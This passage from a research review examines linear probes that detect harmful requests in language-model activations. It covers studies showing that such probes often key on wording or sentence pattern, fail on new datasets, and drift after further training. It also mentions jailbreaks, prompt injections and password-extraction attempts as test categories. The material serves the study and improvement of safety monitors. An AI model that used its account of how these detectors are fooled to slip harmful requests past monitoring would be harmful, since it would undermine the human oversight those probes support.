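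The angle between the directions from these two readings averaged 73° across the four models with chat formatting, ranging from 63° in Gemma-3 to 78° in Qwen2.5. Each direction still separated the two groups of prompts when applied to activations read the other way, with AUROCs of 0.906 to 0.996. A direction 73° from the line between the two groups' averages captures 29% of the distance between them, since cos 73° ≈ 0.29. That is enough to separate the groups if the prompts vary little along it.

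To test whether the two directions carried the same information, Llorente-Saguer subtracted the last-token direction from the activations and fitted new detectors. The AUROCs of detectors that used the last token fell by 0.19 to 0.40, while those of detectors that used the largest values changed by at most 0.020. The harm signal in the largest values therefore does not depend on the last-token direction.

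Llorente-Saguer also concludes that within each reading the signal is concentrated along a single direction, because removing a reading's own mean-difference direction cut the AUROC of a refitted detector to an average of 0.598 for the largest values and 0.780 for the last token. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the AUROC would fall steeply however the network had stored the information. After the removal, the harmful and harmless fitting prompts have the same average activation, so every weighted sum of the activations has the same average for both groups.

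The choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of tokens. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, built directions for whether a prompt looks like a test of the model or an ordinary request. Pairing six ways of announcing a test with six ways of suggesting ordinary use, with identical task text inside the framing, gave 36 directions. Two directions from the same framing but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while two from different framings had a cosine of 0.37 (an angle of about 68°). In four Qwen2.5 models, differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variation in the scores. Llorente-Saguer gave all twelve models the same fitting and test prompts, so their scores may be similar partly because of how easy those prompts are to tell apart.

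### Gemma-3 after instruction tuning

Further training can also change a model's harmful-intent direction. In three of the four families, the mean-difference directions of the base and instruction-tuned models were 17° to 39° apart, and the base model's direction worked almost as well in the instruction-tuned model as that model's own. In Gemma-3, the two directions were 73° apart. On the instruction-tuned model's activations, its own direction had an AUROC of 0.979 and detected 75.1% of harmful prompts, while the base model's direction had an AUROC of 0.922 and detected 17.5%.

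Llorente-Saguer set a new alarm threshold for each test, so an outdated threshold cannot explain this drop. Along the old direction, many harmless prompts now scored as high as harmful ones. A newly fitted direction could still separate the two, so the information was still in the network, but in a different direction from the one the old detector measured. In Gemma-3, two closely related networks scored about equally well with quite different directions, though how well detectors last through further training is a separate question.

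### Available information and a shared concept

Llorente-Saguer used labelled prompts to find the best-performing direction for each model separately. High accuracy in every model shows that each model's activations contain information that separates these prompts, but it does not show whether the models represent that information in the same way.

Hypothetical network A has one number that rises for any harmful request, while hypothetical network B has only separate numbers that rise for requests about weapons, fraud and hacking. A researcher who fits a direction in B on a mixture of all three gets roughly equal weights on the three numbers, and the weighted sum detects harmful requests as well as A's number does. In B, however, the general category of harm exists only in the researcher's sum. A better test would fit the direction on weapons and fraud alone and try it on hacking, which would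 work in A but fail in B.

The twelve models differ somewhat in how they represent harmful intent. In Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3, the directions had AUROCs above 0.92 from early layers onwards. In Qwen2.5, they fell below 0.80 across layers 2 to 20 of 24. A detector that used each activation's angle but not its length stayed above 0.95 in those layers, so the information was present even though a weighted sum detected it poorly.

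Other apparent differences may come from the choice of coordinates. In the earlier Qwen study, Llorente-Saguer measured the angle between each activation and the direction along which harmless prompts vary most. The sign of that direction is arbitrary, so the procedure could equally well have returned its opposite. In the instruction-tuned Qwen3.5, harmful prompts averaged 103° and harmless ones 67°. In Qwen2.5 the order was reversed, at 75° and 101°, which Llorente-Saguer treated as an unexplained difference between the families. Reversing the direction in Qwen2.5 changes the angles to 105° and 79°, which puts harmful prompts on the same side as in Qwen3.5.

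Activations from different model families differ in length, from 896 numbers in Qwen2.5 to 2,048 in Llama-3.2, and can also differ greatly in scale. In Sadeghi and Becker's models, the average variance of a number within each class was about 0.01 in Llama and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma. Unlike Sadeghi and Becker, Llorente-Saguer did not fit maps between models, so the twelve-model study provides no direct evidence on whether one family's harm direction corresponds to another's.

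Models other than chat models also contain information about harm. In *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) fitted linear classifiers in eight models, including BERT, an older network that analyses text but does not answer requests. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of unsafe prompts a classifier catches with the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe. A perfect classifier scores 1. On prompts about finance, BERT averaged 0.955 and a three-billion-parameter Llama model 0.990. On subtle hate speech, BERT scored only 0.688 and the Llama model 0.744. These results make it more plausible that almost any capable text model learns something relevant to harm. They don't show that a single direction represents all kinds of harm, because the researchers fitted a new direction for each subject area.

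### Whether the models use the information

A network may contain information that it never uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the example of information left over from earlier steps of the computation. Llorente-Saguer did not steer the models, and accepts that the experiments do not identify the feature a model uses to recognise harm.

Ermellino and colleagues attempted a causal test. They took the activations of unsafe prompts, subtracted a multiple α of their classifier's direction, and gave the altered activations back to the same classifier. It then classified nearly all the prompts as safe, while random directions had little effect. Subtracting the classifier's own direction was bound to change its classifications. If the direction w has length one, the new score is w·(x − αw) + b = (w·x + b) − α, so a large enough α turns any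 unsafe classification into a safe one. The same reversal would occur whatever the classifier detected, even if it detected only full stops. To learn whether the network uses the direction, the researchers would have had to run its later layers on the altered activations and examine its answers.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features a truth probe detects also affect the answers of a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model. They split the model's activations into 16,384 features, then ranked these by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high in both changed 13% to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number that ranked high only for the probe changed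 about 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The probe had detected some features that affected the model's answers, along with many that had little effect. The same could be true of the harm directions, but detection scores can't show whether it is.

A successful steering experiment would show that a direction affects the model's behaviour, but it would not single out that direction as the model's concept of harmful intent, because other directions may have the same effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, for five traits in two models, many geometrically different vectors changed behaviour in the same way.

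### Intent inferred from the request alone

Llorente-Saguer calls the signal "harmful intent", but the labels describe requests, not the people who make them. If a pharmacist and a poisoner type the same question about the lethal dose of a drug, the network computes the same activations for both, so no detector that reads those activations can tell the two people apart.

The prompts were also short, clean, standalone and in English. Llorente-Saguer did not test harmful projects spread over several harmless-looking messages, or requests disguised to get past a detector. Detection may also be harder in other languages. Ermellino and colleagues fitted a separate classifier for each of 16 languages, and with the three-billion-parameter Llama model the F1 scores ranged from about 0.75 in Arabic to 0.83 in German. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) applied English-trained probes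 to other languages in two larger models and found that the probes were worse at telling harmful prompts from hard harmless ones in languages with fewer resources.

Model size is a smaller concern. In the Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters, each version's own mean-difference direction had an AUROC of at least 0.979, and the directions for different versions of the same model were within 27° of each other. But these checks cover only one model family, and the largest model tested is small by current standards.

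## Probes that detect wording instead of harm

The directions in the twelve-model study worked even on datasets that weren't used to fit them. But Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *False Sense of Security* that probes for malicious requests mostly learn the phrasing of their training datasets.

The probes were trained on the last layer's activation at the last token of each prompt, using seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 families with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe's training data combined one dataset of malicious prompts with one of benign prompts. On held-out prompts from the same two datasets, the probes were more than 98% accurate.

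### Word counts, rewrites and alarming words

A probe that detects meaning should be more accurate than a method that ignores it. Wang and colleagues compared their probes with naive Bayes classifiers, which score a prompt by how often its words or short phrases occur in the malicious and benign training examples. These classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate, and mostly above 95%. Wording alone was therefore nearly enough to separate malicious prompts from benign ones, although the probes could still have used other information. Probes on the first layer of three models were 94% to 98% accurate. A network has hardly begun to combine words at that layer, so this result also suggests that the task required little understanding.

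In a more direct experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced the dangerous words in prompts with harmless ones but kept the sentence pattern, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes, trained on the original prompts, classified 63% to 92% of these harmless rewrites as malicious. When GPT-4o then changed the sentence pattern of the rewrites, most of the errors disappeared. The table shows the share of prompts that probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca classified correctly.

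| Model | Original prompts | Harmless rewrites, same pattern | Harmless rewrites, new pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The middle column is good evidence that the probes rely on sentence patterns or on something else that the rewrites preserve. The last column is weaker evidence, because a probe that calls anything unfamiliar benign would also do well there. Testing the probes on harmful requests reworded in the same way would have ruled that out.

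The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the hard-benign prompts in XSTest. Wang and colleagues attribute this to trigger words such as "kill". But every XSTest prompt is a question, so a probe that had learned to associate questions with malice would make the same errors.

### Near-total failure on new collections

Wang and colleagues also tested probes under distribution shift, a change between the data a detector learns from and the data it meets later. Here the benign training prompts came from Alpaca and the malicious ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, two collections that consist largely of questions. These are the accuracies for Llama-3.1 70B:

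| Malicious training prompts | Same collections | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 85.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, so the probe's accuracy on them is the share it flagged as harmful. Random guessing would have flagged about half. A probe that flags 0.5% has learned something that makes it classify almost all harmful prompts as benign.

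The probes could plausibly have learned to distinguish questions from instructions. Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist mainly of instructions, so the rule "questions are malicious" would fit the training data well and miss nearly all the new harmful prompts. Training the same probes on harmful instructions and harmless questions would test this.

Safety training made little difference. Probes trained on BeaverTailsEval detected 33% to 47% of AdvBench in three base models and 34% to 43% in the instruction-tuned versions.

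### Leaving out one dataset at a time

An unlucky choice of training data could produce a collapse like this. Fomin (2026) ran a more systematic test in *When Benchmarks Lie*, using 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Besides harmful requests, the malicious prompts include jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a secret password. Jailbreaks use role play or other tricks to get round a model's safety training. Prompt injections hide an attacker's instructions in material that the model reads for its user, such as an email.

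Researchers usually test a probe with five-fold cross-validation. They shuffle all the prompts, divide them into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, then repeat until each part has served as the test set. Every dataset then appears in both training and testing, so a probe can score well by learning that text laid out like one dataset's office emails is benign.

In the leave-one-dataset-out procedure, the researcher trains on every dataset except one and tests on that one, and again repeats this until each has served as the test. Fomin merged two closely related datasets, which left 17 rounds. The AUROC fell in all four models:

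| Model | Cross-validation | Leave one dataset out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Results for individual datasets varied far more. In Llama-3.1 8B, the probes detected 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench, and they flagged 17.4% of ordinary office emails from Enron. On InjecAgent, a dataset of instructions hidden in the output of software tools, the probe detected 98.9% of attacks in Llama-3.1 8B and none in Qwen3.5 2B.

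Leaving one dataset out of training can still be too easy a test if a similar dataset remains. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, the share of their prompts that the probe detected fell from 71.1% to 44.6%.

### Features that depend on one dataset

Fomin used a sparse autoencoder to find out what the probes had learned. This is a second network that converts each activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero. Each number is called a feature, and researchers hope each feature corresponds to one recognisable idea. The autoencoder for Llama-3.1 8B has 131,072 features, of which about 47 are nonzero for a typical token.

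A probe trained on these features gives each one a weight. Fomin's retention score measures how much of that weight survives when a dataset is missing from training:

retention = smallest value, over all datasets i, of (weight without dataset i ÷ weight with all datasets)

Suppose that the training data consist of harmful instructions, attacks written as emails, and everyday questions. One feature responds to dangerous chemicals and another to email headers. (The numbers are invented.)

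| Training data | Weight on chemicals | Weight on email headers |
|---|---|---|
| All three datasets | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Without harmful instructions | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Without email attacks | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| Without everyday questions | 2.1 | 1.4 |

The chemicals feature has a retention of 1.6 ÷ 2.0 = 0.8. The email feature has a retention of 0.3 ÷ 1.5 = 0.2, because it predicted malice only while the email attacks were in the training data. Fomin calls a feature a dataset shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By that rule, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features in Llama-3.1 8B (28%) were shortcuts, as were 22 of 50 in Gemma-3 27B (44%). The share in the Llama model falls to 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and rises to 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

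A feature can score low without being superficial. Nearly all the password-extraction attempts came from one dataset, Mosscap, which also accounted for six of the Llama model's shortcuts. Even a feature that recognised attempts to extract a secret would therefore lose much of its weight without Mosscap. Removing all 14 shortcuts changed the average AUROC on the mixed datasets by only 0.001, so Fomin does not claim that they cause the fall in performance.

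Another classifier, trained on the same features, identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. A probe could therefore easily take a shortcut by recognizing the dataset instead of malice, but this result doesn't show that one has, since the datasets also differ in subject matter. Fomin tested this more directly by removing the 16 directions that best identified the dataset. If these directions had provided only a misleading shortcut, removing them should have improved the probe's accuracy on left-out datasets. Accuracy instead fell by 1.75 percentage points, compared with 0.02 for removing random directions. Some of the information that identifies a dataset is apparently also useful for detecting malice.

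### Threshold failure and ranking failure

A probe's accuracy can fall sharply on new data for two different reasons. In this invented example, the probe flags any prompt that scores above 5.

| Data | Harmless scores | Harmful scores | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original collection | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1.00 | 4 of 4 |
| New collection A | −3, −2, −1, 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.00 | 0 of 4 |
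| New collection B | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.5, 1.5, 3.5, 4.5 | 0.50 | 0 of 4 |

Collection A shows a threshold failure. All the scores have dropped, but harmful prompts still score higher than harmless ones, and a threshold of 0.5 would separate them perfectly. Collection B shows a ranking failure, because any threshold low enough to catch all four harmful prompts would also flag every harmless one.

On new data, a probe's threshold can stop working, and so can its ranking of harmful inputs above harmless ones. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) reports that a change in wording can make a harmfulness detector's threshold unreliable while the ranking still works, and that stronger surface changes can ruin the ranking too. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) finds that harmless updates to a model can shift the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold while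 barely changing the AUROC. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) reports a ranking failure in probes on models that take both images and text. On a new benchmark, probes aimed at a 5% false-positive rate caught only 6.9% to 14.8% of hazards, even with thresholds chosen using the test labels. Probes trained on that benchmark caught 34.4% to 88.9%.

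Fomin's figures mix the two kinds of failure. The AUROC of 0.912 is computed on pooled scores from 17 probes, so differences in scale between probes can lower it even if each probe ranks its own test set well. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 for some datasets to 0.73 for another. Ranking itself also failed in some cases, with AUROC within single datasets ranging from 0.994 down to 0.655.

Wang and colleagues report accuracy, which only loosely constrains how well a probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. The Llama-3.1 70B probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged 5.4% of Dolly's harmless prompts and 0.5% of HarmBench's harmful ones. Those two figures are compatible with any AUROC from about 0.005 to 0.946. Raising the threshold until the probe flagged only 1% of Dolly would not help, because it would then catch at most 0.5% of HarmBench. In six of the seven models, the probes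 trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged a larger share of Dolly than of HarmBench.

In the twelve-model study, by contrast, Llorente-Saguer's directions detected 59.6% of HarmBench prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. The study set a new threshold for each test, which ruled out threshold failures, but the training data probably do more to explain the higher detection rate. The harmful and harmless training prompts were both mainly instructions, so telling questions from instructions was a much less useful shortcut for separating them. HarmBench also resembles AdvBench more than it resembles ForbiddenQuestions. The choice of token can matter too. In Fomin's study, moving from the last token of the user's message to the last token of the whole formatted prompt raised detection on HarmBench from 42.8% to 65.0%.

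Schwarz applied nearly the same recipe as Llorente-Saguer to five larger models and found that the results depended heavily on the test. The directions separated other AdvBench prompts from XSTest's hard-benign ones with AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999. The AUROCs fell to between 0.701 and 0.860 on 70 pairs of requests, each with a harmful and a harmless request on the same topic.

In Llama-3.1 8B, where the AUROC fell from 0.998 to 0.701, the harmful request still scored higher than its harmless partner on the same topic in 58 of the 70 pairs. However, many harmless requests on one topic scored higher than harmful requests on another. With the original threshold, the probe flagged all 70 harmful requests and 69 of the 70 harmless ones, although it had flagged none of XSTest's 250 prompts. New thresholds chosen on matched pairs still gave an average error rate of 23% to 33% across the five models.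 A probe that mainly detects risky subject matter could therefore still reach an AUROC near 0.98 on new benchmarks.

### How a probe can miss a concept that the network has

Wang and colleagues' results show that probes trained on such data often detect wording instead of harm. The models may still represent harm, because a probe learns whatever best separates its training examples, and wording may separate them better than harm does.

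Suppose a network has one number that averages 2 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones, and another that averages 4 for questions and 0 for instructions. Within each group, the two numbers vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. In the training data, every harmful prompt is a question and every harmless prompt is an instruction. Fisher's linear discriminant formula divides each difference in averages by the variance, which is 1, so the weights are 2 for harm and 4 for questions. The average harmful prompt scores 2 × 2 + 4 × 4 = 20 and the average harmless one scores 0, so the threshold is halfway between them, at 10.

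On new data, a typical harmful instruction scores 2 × 2 + 4 × 0 = 4, so the probe classifies it as harmless. It classifies a typical harmless question as harmful, with a score of 2 × 0 + 4 × 4 = 16. Yet the network's harm number alone would separate harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of about 0.92. If the training data had contained equal numbers of questions and instructions in each class, the average question number would have been the same in both classes, and the formula would have put all the weight on the harm number.

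A probe can also appear to detect a concept that a representation lacks. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) tested probes on such a representation. Their accuracy was about 50% when the concept was unrelated to the network's main task, but it rose as the concept and the task became correlated in the data.

Wang and colleagues' study provides some direct evidence that the models it tested can recognise harm. When asked to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, three of the models were right on 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in each of four collections, including HarmBench and AdvBench. These collections are widely used, so the models may have seen them in training. The reported results also do not cover the harmless rewrites, which would have been a better test of meaning.

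A model's stated judgement is also an unreliable measure of what it represents. In Fomin's comparison, Llama-3.1 8B detected 85.8% of harmful requests when asked, against 69.7% for the leave-one-dataset-out probe on the same model. But it detected only 7.1% of indirect prompt injections, while the probe detected 66.7%. Changing the model's instructions moved its detection rate for these attacks between 11% and 93%, with many more false alarms at the upper end.

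*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) provides evidence that activations contain more than word frequencies. The method groups similar activations into regions. In the best layers of instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models, over 98% of harmful prompts fell in regions that contained only harmful prompts. Grouping the same prompts by word frequencies, with the same number of groups, put only 27% of the harmful ones in wholly harmful groups. The activations could still reflect sentence patterns that word frequencies miss.

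### A matched-pair test

To separate harm from wording, a researcher needs harmful and harmless content in each kind of wording:

| Content | Pattern typical of the harmful collection | Different pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | How to make a bomb | Tell me what goes into a bomb |
| Harmless | How to make bread | Tell me what goes into bread |

Wang and colleagues tested every combination except harmful content in a different sentence pattern. With all four versions of many topics, a researcher could first test whether an ordinary probe's score follows the content or the sentence pattern. The researcher could then train a new probe on all four versions of some topics and test it on other topics, in sentence patterns that were also absent from training. All four versions of a topic have to be in the same split, or the probe may be tested on prompts nearly identical to those it was trained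 on.

A word-count classifier should go through the same training and testing, because harmful and harmless requests must differ in at least some of their words, and even careful matching cannot remove every verbal cue. If the new probe succeeds where word counts fail, the network contains information related to harm that the ordinary probe missed. If both succeed, the test prompts still contain verbal cues, so the result is weak evidence that the network represents harm. If both fail despite plenty of training data, the network may lack the concept or may store it in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover.

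*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) shows how much matched training data can change a probe. The researchers studied AI agents that read emails and files, some of which contained an attacker's instructions. A classifier that used only position in the conversation and text length, with no data from the model itself, reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test. The researchers then added two kinds of harmless example to the training data: the same moment in the conversation without the attack, and a harmless notice in the attack's formatting.

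With the same type of classifier, this reduced the median share of attack-free moments that probes flagged from 59% to 17% across six models, and the share of harmless notices they flagged from 95% to 11%. The median AUROC for separating an attack from the same moment without it rose from 0.92 to 0.98. The original probes had therefore missed information that the models' activations contained. But in applications that were absent from training, the AUROC rose only from 0.91 to 0.92. The probes still raised fewer false alarms there, but the share of plainly worded attacks they flagged also fell, from 89% to 58%.

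Schwarz has come closest to the matched test for harmful requests. Classifiers trained on activations from the matched pairs themselves reached AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs in three models, so the activations distinguish harmful from harmless requests on the same topic. But classifiers trained on word counts from the same pairs reached about 0.95, and adding the activations did not clearly improve them.

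Detectors trained without matched pairs give stronger evidence of something beyond vocabulary. Word-count classifiers trained on AdvBench and Alpaca fell to AUROCs of 0.535 to 0.567 on the 70 pairs, compared with 0.701 to 0.860 for the activation directions. Schwarz also fitted detectors on a separate, more varied collection of 3,008 requests in 43 categories, adjusting for how much the activations varied in each direction. These detectors reached AUROCs of 0.945 to 0.974 and ranked the harmful request above its partner in every pair. They also used chat formatting and a different way of combining tokens, so the broader training data may not explain all of the improvement.

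The pairs were also less closely matched than intended. Schwarz used a language model to check all 450 pairs in the study, and it classified 93% as sharing a topic but only 72% as having similarly phrased requests.

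## What further training does to the harm direction

A detector can also fail on the same prompts after the model changes. Developers usually train a base model further into a chat model, and may also train it into a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. An auditor would like to keep using a probe for the base model on these successors. If the probe still works, the harm direction passes at least part of the survival test.

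### One probe on three versions of each model

Tsatsos started from four base models: Llama-3.1-8B and three Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter model specialises in mathematics. Each base model has an instruction-tuned version from its own developer and a reasoning version from DeepSeek. DeepSeek made the reasoning versions by distillation (training one model on the output of another), using about 800,000 examples prepared with its larger R1 model.

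Tsatsos trained each probe on XSTest prompts and applied it to both successors without changing its weights or scaling. The harmless prompts and their harmful counterparts fall into eight groups, and Tsatsos tested each probe on a group left out of its training. The rotation in the table is the angle between the mean-difference harm directions of the base model and its successor, and the last three columns are AUROCs.

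| Successor | Rotation | Base probe on base model | Base probe on successor | Successor's own probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, instruction-tuned | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
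| Qwen2.5-14B, instruction-tuned | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, instruction-tuned | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

Applying the old probe to a successor changed its AUROC by −0.011 to +0.027, and the size of the rotation did not predict the change. But in all eight cases the old probe did worse than a probe trained on that successor, by 0.006 to 0.033. The small changes therefore combine a slight loss from the outdated probe with a gain from the classes being easier to separate in the successors.

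The survival of a harm direction through further training is informative only if the training changed the model. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos also tried versions of the base models trained by reinforcement learning alone. Their activations had cosines of at least 0.9998 with those of the base models, so the probes could hardly have failed on them, and Tsatsos left them out of the main study. The distilled models had changed more, with cosines between 0.79 and 0.96.

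### Why a rotated direction can still separate the classes

In a hypothetical network, activations consist of two numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1 within both the harmless and the harmful prompts. In the base model, harmless prompts average (0, 0) and harmful ones average (2, 0). A probe that uses only the first number has an AUROC of 0.92. After further training, harmful prompts average (2, 1.15), so the harm direction has rotated by 30°. The old probe still has an AUROC of 0.92 because it ignores the second number.

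A new probe could use both numbers. Along its direction, the averages are 2.31 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.95. The old probe is at 30° to that direction and captures 2 of those 2.31 standard deviations, a share of cos 30° ≈ 0.87. Whenever the two classes form round clouds of equal width, a probe at an angle θ to the harm direction keeps a share cos θ of the separation.

For such clouds (with a normal distribution), separation converts to AUROC by the formula

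AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where d is the distance between the averages in standard deviations and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. In the distilled Llama model, the successor's own AUROC of 0.930 corresponds to d = 2.09. A rotation of 35.1° would reduce this to 1.71 and the AUROC to 0.886. The measured value was 0.897.

A loss of 0.04 in AUROC can still matter to anyone running a filter. On the same assumptions, the filter would catch 27% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate, down from 41%. Tsatsos did not report this detection rate, but it was the measure that collapsed in the twelve-model study when Gemma-3's direction rotated by 73°.

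The cosine rule predicts that the old probes would keep 0.82 to 0.86 of the separation available in the distilled models, but they kept 0.88 to 0.98. One possible reason is that real clouds aren't round. If the second number in the example had a standard deviation of 3, a shift of 1.15 along it would give a new probe little extra information, and the old probe would keep 0.98 of the separation despite the same 30° rotation. The successors' own probes are also an imperfect measure of the available separation, since each was trained on only about 400 prompts. The surplus itself is uncertain, because it rests on four averages with wide ranges and the instruction-tuned models showed no consistent surplus.

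### Unrelated directions rotate as much

To check whether a 30° rotation meant that the new training had changed how the model represents harm, Tsatsos used the same prompts to build 38 control directions from labels unrelated to harm. Thirty-five came from every way of dividing the eight groups into two sets of four. The other three were based on whether a prompt began with "How", whether it had a capitalised word after the first, and whether it was longer than the median.

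Distillation rotated the harm direction slightly more than the directions for any of the 35 splits in three families, and slightly less than any of them in the fourth. The differences were about 0.01 in cosine. The direction for prompt length rotated further than the harm direction in every family. Distillation seems to have shifted the whole activation space, with no special effect on harm.

The harm direction stayed about as close to its old position as the direction for an arbitrary split of the prompts did, so it was not unusually stable. Nobody would expect other minds to arrive at that arbitrary split. Tsatsos did not test whether probes for the control labels also kept their accuracy. If they did, we could learn almost nothing specific about harm from the fact that the harm probe kept its accuracy.

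### What the surviving probes detect

Tsatsos also compared the probes with classifiers that used only the text of the prompts. On XSTest, the best text classifier, which counted sequences of three to five characters, had an AUROC of 0.728. The probes scored 0.15 to 0.20 higher, so they detected something that simple counts did not capture.

The probes' advantage over the text classifier was less reliable on OR-Bench, a benchmark for detecting unnecessary refusals. Tsatsos used 1,319 of its harmless prompts that sound harmful and 655 of its toxic ones. The text classifier had an AUROC of 0.640, and the probes on the base models ranged from 0.669 for Llama to 0.840 for the largest Qwen model, an advantage of 0.03 to 0.20. At their default thresholds, these probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and 29% to 42% of the harmless ones. When ordinary Alpaca instructions replaced the harmful-sounding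 harmless prompts, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.944.

The probes also kept working on OR-Bench after the change of model, with AUROCs changing by −0.015 to +0.053. Part of the signal that carried over, though, reflects how dangerous a request sounds, which fits Wang and colleagues' findings about wording.

### Harsher training and less durable directions

Distillation and instruction tuning give a model little reason to stop distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian et al., 2026) examined models after training that taught them to comply with harmful requests. The harm direction turned by 54° on average across five models, and by 72° in one of them. New probes still separated harmful from harmless requests about computer security, with AUROCs above 0.97 in the later layers of all three models tested. But this doesn't show that a probe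 fitted before the training could still tell them apart. By the cosine rule, such a probe would keep only 58% of the separation after a rotation of 54°.

Directions for other properties vary in how well they survive further training. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, transferred truth probes from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to the instruction-tuned version. The transferred probes' accuracy was within four percentage points of that of probes trained on the instruction-tuned model. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, similarly used probes from base models to recover information that the instruction-tuned versions refuse to give.

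Refusal directions survived further training less well. Du and colleagues added a refusal direction to an instruction-tuned model's activations. The model refused every harmless request when the direction was its own, but only 8% when it came from the base model. They computed both directions from AdvBench and Alpaca prompts, much as Llorente-Saguer computed harm directions. However, they chose the layer and token separately for each model, based on how strongly the direction affected refusals, so the two directions may come from different parts of the network. A direction may also still detect harm after it loses its effect on behaviour.

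The first round of chat training may cause most of this change. In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), a refusal direction taken after that round still worked after all but one of the later training methods, across four model families.

### When a base model acquires the direction

The Allen Institute for AI publishes checkpoints, or saved copies, from throughout the training of its OLMo models. In *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, Pace, Maruyama and Pacchiardi followed harm directions through 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, from the untrained network, whose weights are random, to the final chat model. Their report deserves less weight than the studies above because it is exploratory, covers one model, and was posted on the forum LessWrong, whose automated filter had rejected an earlier draft under a rule against AI-written text.

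Directions were computed for each checkpoint from harmful prompts in seven categories and harmless Alpaca prompts. On new prompts from the same collections, the AUROC was around 0.9 even near the start of training, when the network had learned almost nothing. This is possible because even a random network gives each token its own list of numbers, and a weighted sum of those numbers can pick out words that are common in harmful prompts.

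A language model then rewrote the test prompts in different vocabulary. In some categories this lowered the AUROC at early checkpoints to about 0.6 to 0.8, but it was high by the end of training. For violence and privacy, the AUROC stayed near the maximum even in the untrained network, so the rewriting must have left some other cue in place.

The researchers also used Wang and colleagues' harmless rewrites. When the rewrites kept the original sentence pattern, the untrained network scored near chance and the AUROC rose fairly steadily during training. When the rewrites used a new pattern, high scores reappeared at early checkpoints. Networks have learned very little by that stage, so the scores probably came from differences in sentence structure.

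In *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, directions from about step 80,000 onwards also worked on all later checkpoints, including the chat models. Directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 performed worse after chat training. Tsatsos found that directions survived in a similar way, but this test used the original prompts, which still contained all their verbal cues. On those prompts, even the direction from the untrained network eventually scored well on later checkpoints. Directions computed from shuffled labels averaged 0.51, but at late checkpoints individual ones could score very high or very low by chance. Steering gives somewhat better evidence that the later directions are meaningful, because adding those from about step 100,000 onwards to the final model's activations changed how often it refused.

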